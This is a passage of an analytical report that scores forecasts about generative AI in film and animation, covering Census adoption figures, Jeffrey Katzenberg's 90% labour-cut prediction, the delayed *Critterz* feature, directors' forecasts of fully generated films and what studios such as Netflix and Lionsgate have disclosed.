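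Such a large effect makes sense because most business use of AI happens outside production. Among European firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the United States under the new question, with 52% of adopters using AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and 41% in IT. In film, several production studios told Otis that they used AI mainly for email, billing and dealing with vendors. Such a studio could truthfully have answered no in September 2025 and yes in November without changing how it used AI.

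Film's rate under the old question can only be estimated. If the new wording multiplied film's rate by about 1.6, as it did the national rate, then 43% under the new question corresponds to roughly 27% under the old one. If it added the same number of points as it did nationally, the old rate would be about 36%.

| Starting point for film and sound | Rise to 43% as reported | Estimated rise without the wording change |
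|---|---|---|
| 26.1%, December 2023 | 17 points | 1 to 10 points |
| About 16%, March 2024 | 27 points | 11 to 20 points |

The March figure is the better starting point because it agrees with October's. On that basis, AI use in film production probably grew by 11 to 20 percentage points in about two years. That is substantial, but the wording change accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of the apparent rise.

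The change also means that half a year of forecasts can't be scored fairly. Firms that answered between May and October 2025 predicted their use of AI in producing goods or services, but by the dates they were forecasting, the Bureau was asking about AI use in any business function. Scoring those forecasts against the new figures would make the firms look far too cautious.

### Testing the CVL executives' plans

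The Census figures also provide a check on what CVL's executives said about their own companies in late 2023. Of these companies, 25% had a generative AI programme in place, 47% were planning or starting one, 13% had not begun but planned to within three years, 15% were waiting until their concerns about the technology had been resolved, and 1% had no plans. CVL called the first two groups "early adopters", although some of the second had not adopted anything yet.

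If everyone in the 47% had followed through, 72% would now have a programme, including the 25% who already had one. Using film and sound's 43% as the outcome gives a follow-through rate of (43 − 25)/47, or 38%. Adding the 13% who planned to start by the end of 2026 lowers the rate to (43 − 25)/60, or 30%.

The two surveys match only roughly, mostly because of company size. CVL's sample leaned toward large companies, while most firms in the Census sample are small, and larger firms use AI much more. Bonney and colleagues (2026) report that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in the Information, professional services and finance sectors, the rate was 50% to 60%.

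| Later figure used | AI use | Conversion rate of the 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 41% | 34% |
| Film and sound | 43% | 38% |
| Publishing | 46% | 45% |
| Very large firms in Information, professional services and finance | 50–60% | 53–74% |

The last row is closer to the companies CVL surveyed, though many of CVL's respondents worked for smaller firms. It suggests that the plans of large entertainment companies may have been a fairly good guide, and that the 38% figure understates their reliability. But the Census counts a company as a user if it uses any kind of AI for anything, which is a much lower bar than having a generative AI programme, so some of the firms behind the 43% and the 50–60% would not have met CVL's standard. The true conversion rate for CVL's respondents could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

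CVL also made a misleading comparison between its own 25% and the Census finding that 3.9% of businesses economy-wide used AI, which implies that entertainment's rate was more than six times the national one. CVL's figure comes largely from big companies, while the Census figure covers firms of all sizes. Within the Census survey, film and sound's rate in October 2023 was 14.3%, nearly four times the national rate. By the time of Otis's figures, it was only about twice the national rate, at 43% compared with 20%.

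The surveys differ even more on jobs. Three-quarters of CVL's managers reported that generative AI had cut or consolidated jobs, but Bonney and colleagues' 2026 paper, covering the whole economy two years later, found that reductions in employment were rare, at 2%. Firms can consolidate jobs without reducing headcount, and the paper did find that firms using AI in more of their functions tended to have falling employment, but these differences are too small to explain the gap between 75% and 2%.

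### About right nationally, too high in media

US firms as a whole were about right in forecasting the direction, size and timing of their AI adoption. Their forecasts were slightly too high in 2023 and 2024, and by late 2025 the error was too small for the survey to detect reliably.

Firms in the Information sector, which includes film and media, expected their AI use to rise, and it did rise between 2023 and 2026. But in both half-years that allow a check, they expected an increase and use stayed flat or fell. Their forecasts were three to four points too high on average, and they expected the increases too early. The forecasts for film alone cannot be scored with any confidence, because the survey's noise is larger than the changes firms predicted.

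The CVL executives' plans implied 72% adoption, which was too high in both comparisons. Adoption in film and sound was 43%, so the plans missed by 29 points, while a no-change forecast of 25% would have missed by only 18. Among very large firms, adoption was 50–60%, so the plans were closer, at 12 to 22 points too high, than the no-change forecast, which would have been 25 to 35 points too low. Neither survey's forecasts can be scored on cause, because neither included predictions of what would drive adoption.

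## Jeffrey Katzenberg's forecast of 90% less animation labour by late 2026

Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, made a forecast for animation as a whole three years ahead, while the firms in the Census survey were predicting only their own next six months. At the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in Singapore on 9 November 2023, he recalled that in "the good old days" a world-class animated film had taken 500 artists five years. "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now," he added, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*. The forecast therefore fell due on 9 November 2026.

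Katzenberg knew what animation used to cost from chairing Walt Disney Studios in the 1980s and early 1990s, when it made *The Little Mermaid* and *Beauty and the Beast*, and then running DreamWorks Animation, which made *Shrek*. His record with new media is patchier. Quibi, his streaming service, closed in 2020 after seven months, according to TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*. On the same panel he predicted that digital technology would change media ten times as much in the next ten years as it had in the last ten, but nobody will be able to measure that, even in 2033.

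### How a film's labour became "90% of animation jobs"

Reporters immediately disagreed about what would fall by 90%. Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) and TheWrap treated the forecast as one about cost, while Cartoon Brew took it to cover time and labour. Animation Magazine's *Katzenberg Says AI Will Reduce Animation Crews by 90%* and No Film School's *Former DreamWorks CEO Thinks AI Could Cut 90% of Animation Jobs* applied the figure to crews and jobs. Futurism combined cost and jobs, describing films up to 90% cheaper at the expense of 90% of human animators' jobs.

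Katzenberg's forecast was still being reported as a prediction of job losses in 2024. The Animation Guild opened contract talks with the studios that August, and some of its negotiators called the moment "existential". RightsTech's *As AI Encroaches on Hollywood, Animators Say This Is An Existential Moment* (2024) described Katzenberg as having predicted that generative AI could "eradicate" 90% of animation artists' jobs. He had talked about the artists and years needed to make one film, which implies the same cut in jobs only if studios keep making the same number of films.

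Bloomberg quotes Katzenberg as saying "500 artists and years", with no number of years, while Cartoon Brew, TheWrap and No Film School all have "five years". The three matching versions are probably right. Without the number of years, there is no baseline from which to calculate 10%.

### What 10% of a film comes to

Katzenberg's old film took 500 artists five years, or 2,500 artist-years, so a 90% cut would leave 250. A studio could reach that with 50 artists over five years, 500 artists over six months, or about 158 artists over 19 months.

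A stricter reading applies the 10% separately to the number of artists and the number of years. That leaves 50 artists working for six months, or 25 artist-years, a cut of 99%. Katzenberg almost certainly didn't mean that, but a headline with both 90% less time and 90% smaller crews implies it.

| What falls by 90% | Where it has to end up |
|---|---|
| Labour on one film | 250 artist-years, from 2,500 |
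| Time to make one film | Six months, from five years |
| Cost of one film | $10–20 million, from $100–200 million |
| Jobs in animation | One in ten left, if the number of films stays the same |

The cost row uses the usual range for a major animated feature, as SpaceDaily reported it in September 2025. Cost falls by a smaller percentage than labour because the budget also covers voices, music, management and computing. If a $100 million film spends $60 million on artists, cutting their hours by 90% saves $54 million, and the film still costs $46 million plus the cost of the AI tools. A film can therefore meet the labour forecast and still fall far short of the cost forecast.

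Katzenberg's starting figure of 500 artists for five years also looks too big. If an artist costs a studio $100,000 a year, a reasonable assumption for the United States, those 2,500 artist-years come to $250 million. City AM's *The UK film industry isn’t ready for AI animation* puts the budget of Disney's *Elemental* at about $200 million and that of DreamWorks' *Puss in Boots: The Last Wish* at close to $90 million, and those budgets covered everything. Wages were lower in the period Katzenberg was describing, but so were budgets. The crew probably numbered 500 only at its busiest, and far fewer people worked on the film for all five years.

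This makes 250 artist-years an easier target than it sounds. If *Puss in Boots* spent half its budget on artists, it took about 450 artist-years, and cutting that to 250 would be a 44% reduction. So the labour forecast has two versions, a fixed number (250 artist-years) and a proportion (90% less labour than a comparable film would otherwise take). The second is the one people heard, and it is the fairer test.

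### Studio films at the due date

Labour per film would have had to fall by more than half every year to reach 10% of its 2023 level in three years. At a steady rate of decline, a film in September 2025 would have needed about a quarter of the 2023 labour. SpaceDaily still gave a three-year cycle and a $100–200 million budget as the norm that month, and The Ankler gave two to four years and hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures don't suggest that labour had fallen by three-quarters.

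These are journalists' rules of thumb, though, and they are based on past films. A film released in 2026 after three years of work began in 2023, when the tools were much worse. The most generous reading of Katzenberg's forecast is that a studio *starting* a film in November 2026 would need only a tenth of the labour. The first results would then arrive in about May 2027, and a studio that chose to use 50 artists for five years would finish in 2031.

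Studio heads' promises at the due date are a better guide to films that are only starting. On 10 November 2026, one day after the forecast fell due, Lang (2026) reported in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* that Skydance's David Ellison wanted to cut $6 billion a year in costs. Ellison was promising that AI would make film production faster and cheaper without replacing artists. Skydance's $87 billion of debt gave him a strong motive to claim a 90% saving, so he would surely have emphasised one if the company's animators had already achieved it.

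Netflix's use of generative AI is another reason to doubt that wide adoption brings savings on this scale. Netflix used generative AI workflows on nearly 300 titles in the first half of 2026, according to Cartoon Brew's *Mexican Animation Crisis; Netflix’s AI Surge; ‘Avatar’s’ Two Token Theaters*. But that figure includes a title whether AI cleaned up one shot or a hundred, and it doesn't measure hours saved.

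### Animators' jobs

Employment figures are little help in testing the forecast. Film and video companies employed only about 6,900 animators and special effects artists in 2024, so a 90% cut would have removed about 6,200 jobs. In principle, the much larger fall in film employment could obscure a cut of that size.

Katzenberg's forecast probably isn't coming true. Otis College's evidence on exposed occupations points the other way, and the big studios were still open. Taylor (2026), in *What's Going on With Skydance's Animation Studios?*, reported in early November 2026 that Skydance now owned Paramount Animation, Skydance Animation and Warner Bros. Animation, and asked whether it would cut one of them. Skydance wouldn't have three such studios to choose between if the industry had lost 90% of its artists.

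Skydance's merger also shows how animators can lose work for reasons unrelated to generative AI. If the company closes a studio because it has two others, its headcount will fall just as it would after automation. Cartoon Brew reported in 2026 that Ánima Estudios in Mexico had paused production amid a restructuring, layoffs and allegations of unpaid wages.

### Critterz, the film that was meant to prove it

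Katzenberg's forecast was about the labour a film *will take*, which is a claim about capability. One good film made with a tenth of the usual labour would go a long way towards proving it, whatever the rest of the industry did. The best-known attempt is *Critterz*, a feature-length cartoon about woodland creatures, which Chad Nelson, a creative strategist at OpenAI, first made as a short in 2023. Nelson and two companies, Vertigo Films in London and Native Foreign in Los Angeles, announced the feature in September 2025, with a budget under $30 million, a nine-month schedule and a premiere planned for the Cannes festival in May 2026.

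The *Critterz* premiere didn't happen. According to The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model*, the producers had built the film on OpenAI's tools, including the video generator Sora, which they used to make sequences. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026. The website and app went offline on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which lets other software use the model. At Cannes, the sales company AGC could show buyers only first-look footage. On 22 May, Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that the producers were looking for a new AI partner and a distributor, and planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027.

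The loss of Sora is a fair but probably incomplete excuse. A film due on screen in May should have been nearly finished by March, and the API was due to stay available for another six months. Either the work was already well behind schedule or the producers expected to keep regenerating shots until late in the process. Both would suggest that nine months was too short.

From the announcement to the planned release is 16 to 19 months. How much time that saves depends on what counts as normal.

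| Normal production time | Saving at the planned nine months | Saving at 16–19 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 63% | 21–33% |
| Three years | 75% | 47–56% |
| Four years | 81% | 60–67% |
| Five years (Katzenberg's figure) | 85% | 68–73% |

No combination reaches 90%, not even the original plan compared with the slowest kind of film. The comparison is rough and could understate or overstate the time saved. The producers may finish the film some time before they release it, which would make production faster than the last column implies. But they started with characters from an existing short, while a studio's three years include development.

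*Critterz* comes closer to a 90% reduction on cost. At $30 million it would be 70% cheaper than a $100 million film, 85% cheaper than *Elemental* and 67% cheaper than *Puss in Boots*. It would reach cinemas at a tenth of the cost of a Pixar feature, as City AM imagined, only if the Pixar feature cost $300 million, which is well above the usual range. "Under $30 million" might mean $20 million, which would be 90% cheaper than the most expensive typical film. The cost might also grow, since the producers have had to replace a large part of their toolset and keep working for most of another year.

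Studios spend very different amounts on animated features depending on the crew, the look and how often the director starts again, so a low budget alone isn't evidence of AI savings. *Elemental* cost more than twice as much as *Puss in Boots*, and generative AI explains none of that gap, because both films came out before Katzenberg made the forecast.

Labour is the hardest part to test, because the film's artist-years can't be estimated reliably without a confirmed crew size. At $100,000 per artist-year, the $30 million budget would pay for at most 300 artist-years. It also had to cover voices, music and computing, so the total is probably below Katzenberg's 250. But the same would be true of any $30 million cartoon made without AI, so a total below 250 is better evidence that the figure is loose than that AI reduced the labour needed.

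The Sora closure also casts doubt on claimed savings from these tools. The Next Web reported that the Sora app had used about $1 million of computing a day while its audience fell from a peak of about a million users to less than half that. If OpenAI charged less than Sora cost to run, film-makers who budgeted on its prices were partly counting a subsidy as a productivity gain. A studio that builds its production around another company's model can also lose access with little warning. Disney had committed $1 billion to a partnership and reportedly learned of the shutdown less than an hour before the public did.

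### Where the remaining labour is

*The Furry Wild West*, an animated feature that the AI studio Arcana Labs announced in August 2026, shows why a 90% cut is difficult. *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* (Cheng, 2026) reports that artists will produce the script, characters, settings and storyboards (the drawings that plan each shot), and that AI will then add the movement between still images.

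In a production like this, AI can't cut total labour by more than the share taken up by the stages it handles. Suppose the stages after storyboarding make up 70% of the labour and AI removes 90% of the work in them. Total labour then falls by 63% (0.7 × 0.9). Even if AI did all the work in those stages, the saving would be only 70%. To reach 90%, it would also have to take over most of the writing, design and planning, which Arcana has chosen to leave to people.

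Working animators' accounts suggest that AI isn't close to cutting labour by 90% yet either. For the visual effects company owner who told Otis about artists repairing AI output, the reduction was about zero. Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica made an 11-minute version of *Don Quixote* with AI. *Making an 11-minute animated short using AI exposed serious creative limits* (Dean, 2026) is an interview with them that covers what AI still can't do and the unease it causes. An 11-minute short is also easier to make than a 90-minute feature, which has to keep the same characters and style consistent for about eight times as long.

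Animation labour is hard to cut partly because animators shape a character's performance. Tim Webber, chief creative officer of the effects company Framestore, told VFX Voice that many animators see themselves as actors who give invisible performances, and that their subtleties and mannerisms make a character great. He wasn't hostile to AI, which he said was already "baked into" many of Framestore's tools. The magazine found the mood at four large effects and animation companies optimistic. But people who expect AI to get them "to the creative faster" expect to spend the saved time on creative work, which would improve the film without reducing labour costs much.

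Lake (2025), in *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, argued that AI would make no significant financial difference to film and television, and blamed their high costs on the streaming companies' spending race. This forecast may be too pessimistic for animation, where a larger share of the budget goes on work done at a computer.

### What Katzenberg says now

Katzenberg hasn't backed away from the forecast. In a 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Hollywood titan believes AI is a 'revolutionary moment' reshaping industries*, the DreamWorks founder described "incredible exuberance" among people building AI companies. On 23 September, less than seven weeks before the forecast was due, he posted a 2,377-word essay on X urging Hollywood to negotiate the terms of AI's use instead of trying to make it disappear. *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*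 (Knapp, 2026) quotes the essay's central warning that "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance."

The essay also returned to the 2023 forecast, and Lang (2026), in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, wrote that Katzenberg doubled down on it. But Lang's article gives a softer version, in which Katzenberg had predicted that AI *could* reduce time and cost by *as much as* 90%. Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026) gives nearly the same version and adds "eventually". In 2023 Katzenberg said flatly that a film wouldn't take 10% as much. A 20% saving would be consistent with "as much as 90%", so the softer version is almost impossible to get wrong. It's unclear whether Katzenberg or the reporters softened it.

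Katzenberg now also predicts more jobs. He wrote that as barriers and costs come down, "more films will get made, not fewer", and he told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that there would be more jobs too. The closer the labour saving comes to his forecast of 90%, the harder that job growth is to achieve. If each film takes a tenth of the labour, studios have to make ten times as many films to employ the same number of artists. If the saving is only 50%, they have to make twice as many.

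Audiences would also have to watch them, and on Steam, by comparison, most of the newest releases have found very few players. Cheaper production increases supply, but employment for artists depends on somebody paying for the result.

In the essay, Katzenberg concedes that when recorded sound put cinema orchestra musicians out of work, "those pit jobs did not come back". He also recalls the artists DreamWorks displaced when it stopped making hand-drawn features. But he argues that sound created the movie musical, the modern score and sound design, which together were far larger than what they replaced. When an artist he had known for decades asked whether an AI video meant the end of the profession, he answered, "Certainly not." Lang's main criticism is that he barely explains how the gains would create work for the people who lose their jobs. It's a good criticism, because a pit violinist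 in 1929 couldn't simply become a sound engineer.

Katzenberg also has a financial interest in the outcome. His investment firm, WndrCo, has backed Cartwheel, which makes AI tools for 3D character animation, and Reactor, a real-time AI video company. In September 2026 he was planning an AI animation studio with the former head of OpenAI's Sora. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* describes a startup that would train its own video models and try to win over film-makers. Sora's closure left *Critterz* looking for a replacement, a problem the new company would avoid by training its own models.

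An interest like this doesn't make the forecast insincere, since people often invest in what they believe in. But not all of WndrCo's partners expected a revolution. In December 2024 one partner, Jaswa, told Del Rey (2024) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, was a long way off. The firm was betting on tools that would keep improving industries without destroying them. Steady improvement is hard to reconcile with animation needing only a tenth of the labour by late 2026.

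### The verdict on each meaning

Katzenberg's forecast of 90% less labour was far too high for ordinary studio films, and its date was too early. A saving that large would have shown up in budgets, schedules or at least studio owners' boasts, and it appears in none of them. The size of the error is uncertain because no direct count of artist-years exists for 2026 releases. The forecast was probably about right that labour would fall, since AI does take over some tedious tasks, though fixing its output can use up the time saved.

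For a single film, the forecast savings in time and cost were both too high. The original schedule for *Critterz* fell short of a 90% saving, and the film missed that schedule. The cost forecast came closest, with a planned saving of roughly 70% to 85% against a typical major feature. The labour forecast can't be scored on *Critterz* without a crew figure. Katzenberg had also set the condition that the film be "world-class", which nobody could judge because *Critterz* had not come out by 9 November 2026. Other AI-made features reached audiences before then, but finishing a film is a much lower bar than making one comparable to *Shrek*.

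Katzenberg never forecast that 90% of animation jobs would disappear, and the people who repeated that claim as a prediction overestimated the fall. None of these readings can be scored on whether AI was the cause, because the predicted 90% fall didn't happen.

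## Directors' forecasts of fully generated films, and what studios disclosed

Katzenberg expected animated films to still need some artists, but far fewer. Joe Russo, co-director of *Avengers: Endgame*, went further, predicting in April 2023 that AI would make an entire film within two years. Ben Affleck, the actor and director, predicted in November 2024 that films would be among the last things AI replaced, but said that visual effects workers were already in trouble. By December 2026 film-makers had released AI-generated features in cinemas and studios had disclosed some of their own uses of AI, so parts of Russo's and Affleck's forecasts can be checked.

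### What the directors predicted

Director Joe Russo made his forecast in a conversation with the film site Collider and Donald Mustard, then chief creative officer of the games company Epic. According to The A.V. Club's *Avengers: Endgame director Joe Russo expects a fully AI movie within two years*, he expected a fully AI-made film by about April 2025. This forecast concerns what AI would be able to do, not how widely it would be adopted. His example was a viewer who comes home and asks a streaming service for a 90-minute romantic comedy starring themselves and Marilyn Monroe.

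The example also sets a high bar, because a film would not meet it if software generated the pictures but people wrote the script, spoke the parts and edited the result. Most later arguments about whether Russo was right are about which kind of film counts.

At an investor conference run by the broadcaster CNBC, the interviewer asked Affleck whether Netflix could one day make its own James Bond film with recreated actors. MovieMaker quotes him answering that it wasn't possible then and was "highly unlikely" in the future, and that films would be among the last things AI replaced. According to Fortune (2024), he called AI a "craftsman at best" because he thought language models only recombine what already exists. He was much gloomier about effects work. The Decoder's *Ben Affleck says AI is "going to hammer" the visual effects industry* reports that he expected AI to "hammer that space" and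 said it was already happening.

Affleck's answer about Bond concerns what the software can do, while his remark about effects predicts that studios will use the tools, prices will fall and people will lose work. He gave no date for either. He also said in that interview that viewers would eventually be able to pay about $30 for a custom episode of the television drama *Succession*, though it would be a bit janky. That is close to Russo's romantic comedy, so the two men disagreed mainly about how soon software would generate whole stories and how good they would be.

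Affleck knew more about the tools than he disclosed. Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, an article on a Russian film trade site, says that he had quietly founded InterPositive, an AI film technology company, in 2022. Netflix bought it in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million (Fortune, 2026). His forecast that AI will take over the expensive technical work while directors keep control is also a good sales pitch for a company that sells AI tools to directors. But Russo, who had said that he sat on the boards of AI companies, reached a very different conclusion, so a stake in the technology doesn't by itself explain either forecast.

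James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, set the longest deadline. In July 2023 he told Canada's CTV News that we should wait 20 years and take AI seriously if it had won an Oscar for best screenplay by then. This is more a challenge than a forecast, but it has a date (2043) and a clear test. It is a strange test, though, because the film academy can change its rules to exclude AI scripts, however good they are.

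### The generated features so far

Small AI features existed before Russo's deadline. In 2024, months ahead of it, AiMation Studios released *Where the Robots Grow*, an 87-minute animated film made largely with AI tools. Russo's forecast was therefore correct on the loosest reading, but hardly anyone in the film business thought this settled the matter. The next test was whether a generated film could get into cinemas and attract an audience.

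*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science fiction thriller from China's Bona Film Group, was the first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release in China, in October 2026. It cost $1.5 million and had taken about $180,000 by 26 October, which is 12% of its budget before deducting the cinemas' share (Ganglani, 2026, *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*). Reactions on Chinese social media were mixed. One viewer claimed to be "totally traumatized", while another liked how cheaply such films could tell a story. Bona's chief operating officer, Jiang Defu, defended the film as an experiment that somebody had to try first.

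The first American release, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, followed on 4 December. It is a dystopian anthology by Zack London, who built an online following with AI-generated clips under the name Gossip Goblin. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reports that generative AI created every image. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), actors performed all the voices, people made the music, and the team of about 31 worked 60-hour weeks for a year.

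If all 31 worked those hours for the full year, the film took about 47 person-years of 40-hour weeks (31 × 60/40). The actual figure is probably lower, because crews rarely stay the same size. Even 47 is less than a fifth of the 250 artist-years that Katzenberg's forecast would have allowed a major animated feature. The comparison favors the tools, though, because London never had to keep one set of characters looking the same for a whole feature. The film tells four separate stories (Takahashi, 2026, *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*).

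*First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) reports mixed early reviews. The Los Angeles run ends on 10 December and the wide release is due on 22 January 2027, so the film's commercial result is still unknown. Its trailer had 16 million views by early November, but *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) describes heavy resistance to AI-made films among younger audiences. A good result would be hard to interpret, since London has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers who might go to see anything he made.

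Established film-makers have done no better. Critics "viciously panned" Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, which used AI, at Cannes in 2026, according to Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026). *Critterz* missed its premiere at the same festival. Stereogum is openly hostile to AI films, but no AI feature has yet been received well enough to prove it wrong.

### Where generated stories did take over

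AI has spread fastest in microdramas, a format that neither Russo nor Affleck mentioned. These are serials with very short episodes, which people mostly watch on phones. Ganglani cites the Chinese magazine Caixin, which found that AI had generated more than 95% of the 120,000-plus microdramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026, up from close to zero a year earlier. The cost has fallen to as little as $3,000 each, so the budget of *Sanxingdui* would have paid for 500.

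Chinese audiences accept the microdramas, even though these contain things Affleck thought AI couldn't handle, such as stories and performances. But Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the same public is highly sceptical of AI in major features. He doubted that people would go to a cinema for an AI film unless it matched *Avatar* or the Chinese animated hit *Nezha 2*.

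What AI can replace therefore seems to depend at least as much on the audience's expectations as on whether the task involves performance. Someone who buys a ticket to a 90-minute film has plenty of time to notice a lifeless expression or a plot that goes nowhere, flaws that someone watching a two-minute episode on a train probably forgives.

### What Netflix has disclosed

Netflix has disclosed more than any other studio. In July 2025 its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said the company had used generated footage in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series, for a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. TVBEurope reported that the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional tools. The collapse was one scene in a six-episode series, according to Entrepreneur's *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show*.

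Ten times faster means 90% less time, the same figure as Katzenberg's. But if the collapse would normally have taken up, say, 2% of the effects work on the series, a 90% saving on it would cut the total effects work by 1.8%, and the cost of the whole series by much less.

A year later Netflix had a larger example. It generated 17 minutes of *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary series, twice as fast and at half the cost, according to Fortune (2026). If each episode lasts an hour, those minutes are about 6% of the running time, and halving their cost saves about 3% of the budget, provided every minute normally costs the same. But historical battles cost more than interviews. If the generated minutes would normally have cost five times as much as the others, the saving rises to about 12%. That is a lot of money for a studio, but the series is still far from fully generated.

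Both calculations assume that Netflix would have made the sequences anyway. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) casts doubt on this by saying that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. Where that is true, AI saved nothing and added the cost of the extra shots. This is a problem for Affleck's forecast about effects workers, since directors could order more effects if they became cheaper.

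Netflix also says in the July letter that the generative AI work on its roughly 300 titles is most concentrated in post-production, and that use is "scaling quickly" from concept to delivery. Otis College's earlier description of Netflix's focus as advertising and merchandising looks out of date. Netflix names three productions, *The American Experiment*, India's *Glory* and Brazil's *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, and gives enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots as examples of what the tools made.

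Netflix's purchase of Affleck's company, InterPositive, is probably the best evidence that Netflix expects the savings to grow. Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says the purchase was meant to give its creators more generative AI tools. The $600 million price is 3% of Netflix's projected content spending of about $20 billion a year, so modest savings would soon cover it. In July 2026, though, Sarandos still described the results as "early days".

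### Lionsgate, Amazon and the size of the claims

Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, made the most ambitious deal in September 2024, when it agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a custom model on its film and television library. Michael Burns, the studio's vice chairman, expected to save "millions and millions of dollars". In 2025 he suggested that AI would let the studio turn an existing film into an anime version within about three hours.

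TheWrap reported in September 2025 that the project had run into trouble. Lionsgate's library was too small to train a good video model, and it was unclear what rights the studio had over the actors' likenesses and other people's work in its films. Lionsgate said it was pleased with its AI work, but no film from the custom model has appeared that would support the claim about savings. The prediction of a three-hour anime version looks like another capability forecast that came too early.

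Jon Erwin, the creator of Amazon's biblical drama *House of David*, used more than 350 AI-generated shots in its second season in 2025. The season's eight episodes might contain around 6,000 shots, in which case about 6% were generated.

| Production or deal | Claimed saving | Share of the production |
|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta*, Netflix | One sequence ten times faster | One scene in six episodes |
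| *The American Experiment*, Netflix | Half the cost, twice the speed | 17 minutes of five episodes, perhaps 6% |
| *House of David*, Amazon | Lower cost, no figure | Over 350 shots, perhaps 6% |
| Lionsgate and Runway | "Millions and millions of dollars" | None stated |

More precise claims of savings cover smaller parts of a production. Studios also choose which examples to announce and are unlikely to publicize sequences that artists had to redo by hand, so these figures are closer to the best results so far than to typical ones.

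### Uses that viewers never hear about

Affleck's own film shows how little a studio or director has to tell the public about using AI. He used it "for lots of things" in *Animals*, a Netflix crime thriller released in October 2026, but wouldn't say which. The News International's *Ben Affleck defends decision to use AI in new movie 'Animals'* (2026) quotes his reason: film-makers create an illusion, and a magician doesn't start the show by pointing out the hidden rabbit. According to Фильм Про, most of the use was in post-production. *Animals* is a grounded story about a mayoral candidate whose son has been kidnapped, so viewers would have no particular reason to suspect AI.

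Work that never reaches the screen is even harder to trace. Cartoon Brew reports that the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Netflix series, used AI for previsualisation (rough moving versions of scenes that help a crew plan the shoot). Nobody could tell this from the finished episodes. Clean-up jobs, such as removing fan noise from a recording, are also hard to trace because nobody notices them when they are done well.

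Netflix requires its productions to disclose generative AI use to the company. It published rules for them after the *El Eternauta* announcement, and Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings* highlights that creators should flag early any generated elements that would appear on screen. This helps Netflix manage its legal risk but doesn't inform viewers. Film has no public label like Steam's, so the studios' disclosures show only the minimum extent of their generative AI use, and there is no good way to estimate the rest.

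### What contracts and awards rules require

The writers', actors' and directors' union contracts set rules for studios' use of AI, but none of these rules required studios to tell audiences about it. Under the contract that ended the 2023 writers' strike, a studio had to tell a writer if any material it handed over was AI-generated. It couldn't require the writer to use AI or treat AI text as a writer's work when assigning credit. The actors' contract of the same year required consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. The directors' contract required that people perform directors' duties.

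The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in 2025 that the contracts protected actors, writers and directors but not other workers, and that the jobs most at risk were mostly in post-production.

Affleck forecast that AI would hit effects work and spare writing, acting and directing, and Hollywood studios have concentrated their use of it in post-production. That doesn't clearly support his forecast, because the contracts alone could have produced the same pattern even if the tools had been equally good at everything. China's microdramas were made outside those contracts, and AI took over their stories and performances. Some mixture of contracts, audience standards and limited tools probably explains the Hollywood pattern, but the studios' disclosures don't show how much each contributed.

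A director of Guillermo del Toro's standing can also keep generative AI out of a film, whatever the studio wants. Del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use it.

In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which runs the Oscars, said that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, and that voters should consider how central a human was to the work. In November 2026 it ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated feature award because its rules define animation as a human craft. According to Inquisitr, the producers had been presenting the film to cinemas as animation because they thought that would make exhibitors more comfortable. They also told exhibitors that the film was "human-made".

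### Effects against performance and story

Film-makers have adopted AI most readily where they can quickly tell whether the output is good enough. Some of these jobs have one right answer, such as the wire removal and rotoscoping that Otis's interviewees described. Others have many acceptable results, such as a shot of a collapsing building, but a supervisor can judge the shot within seconds and the audience sees it only briefly.

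Performance is harder because small errors matter and build up over the length of a film. Even *London*, in which every image was generated, used actors for all the voices. Netflix used AI to make actors look younger in the opening flashback of *Happy Gilmore 2*, but according to Cartoon Brew, the process relied on volumetric capture, which records a real person in three dimensions.

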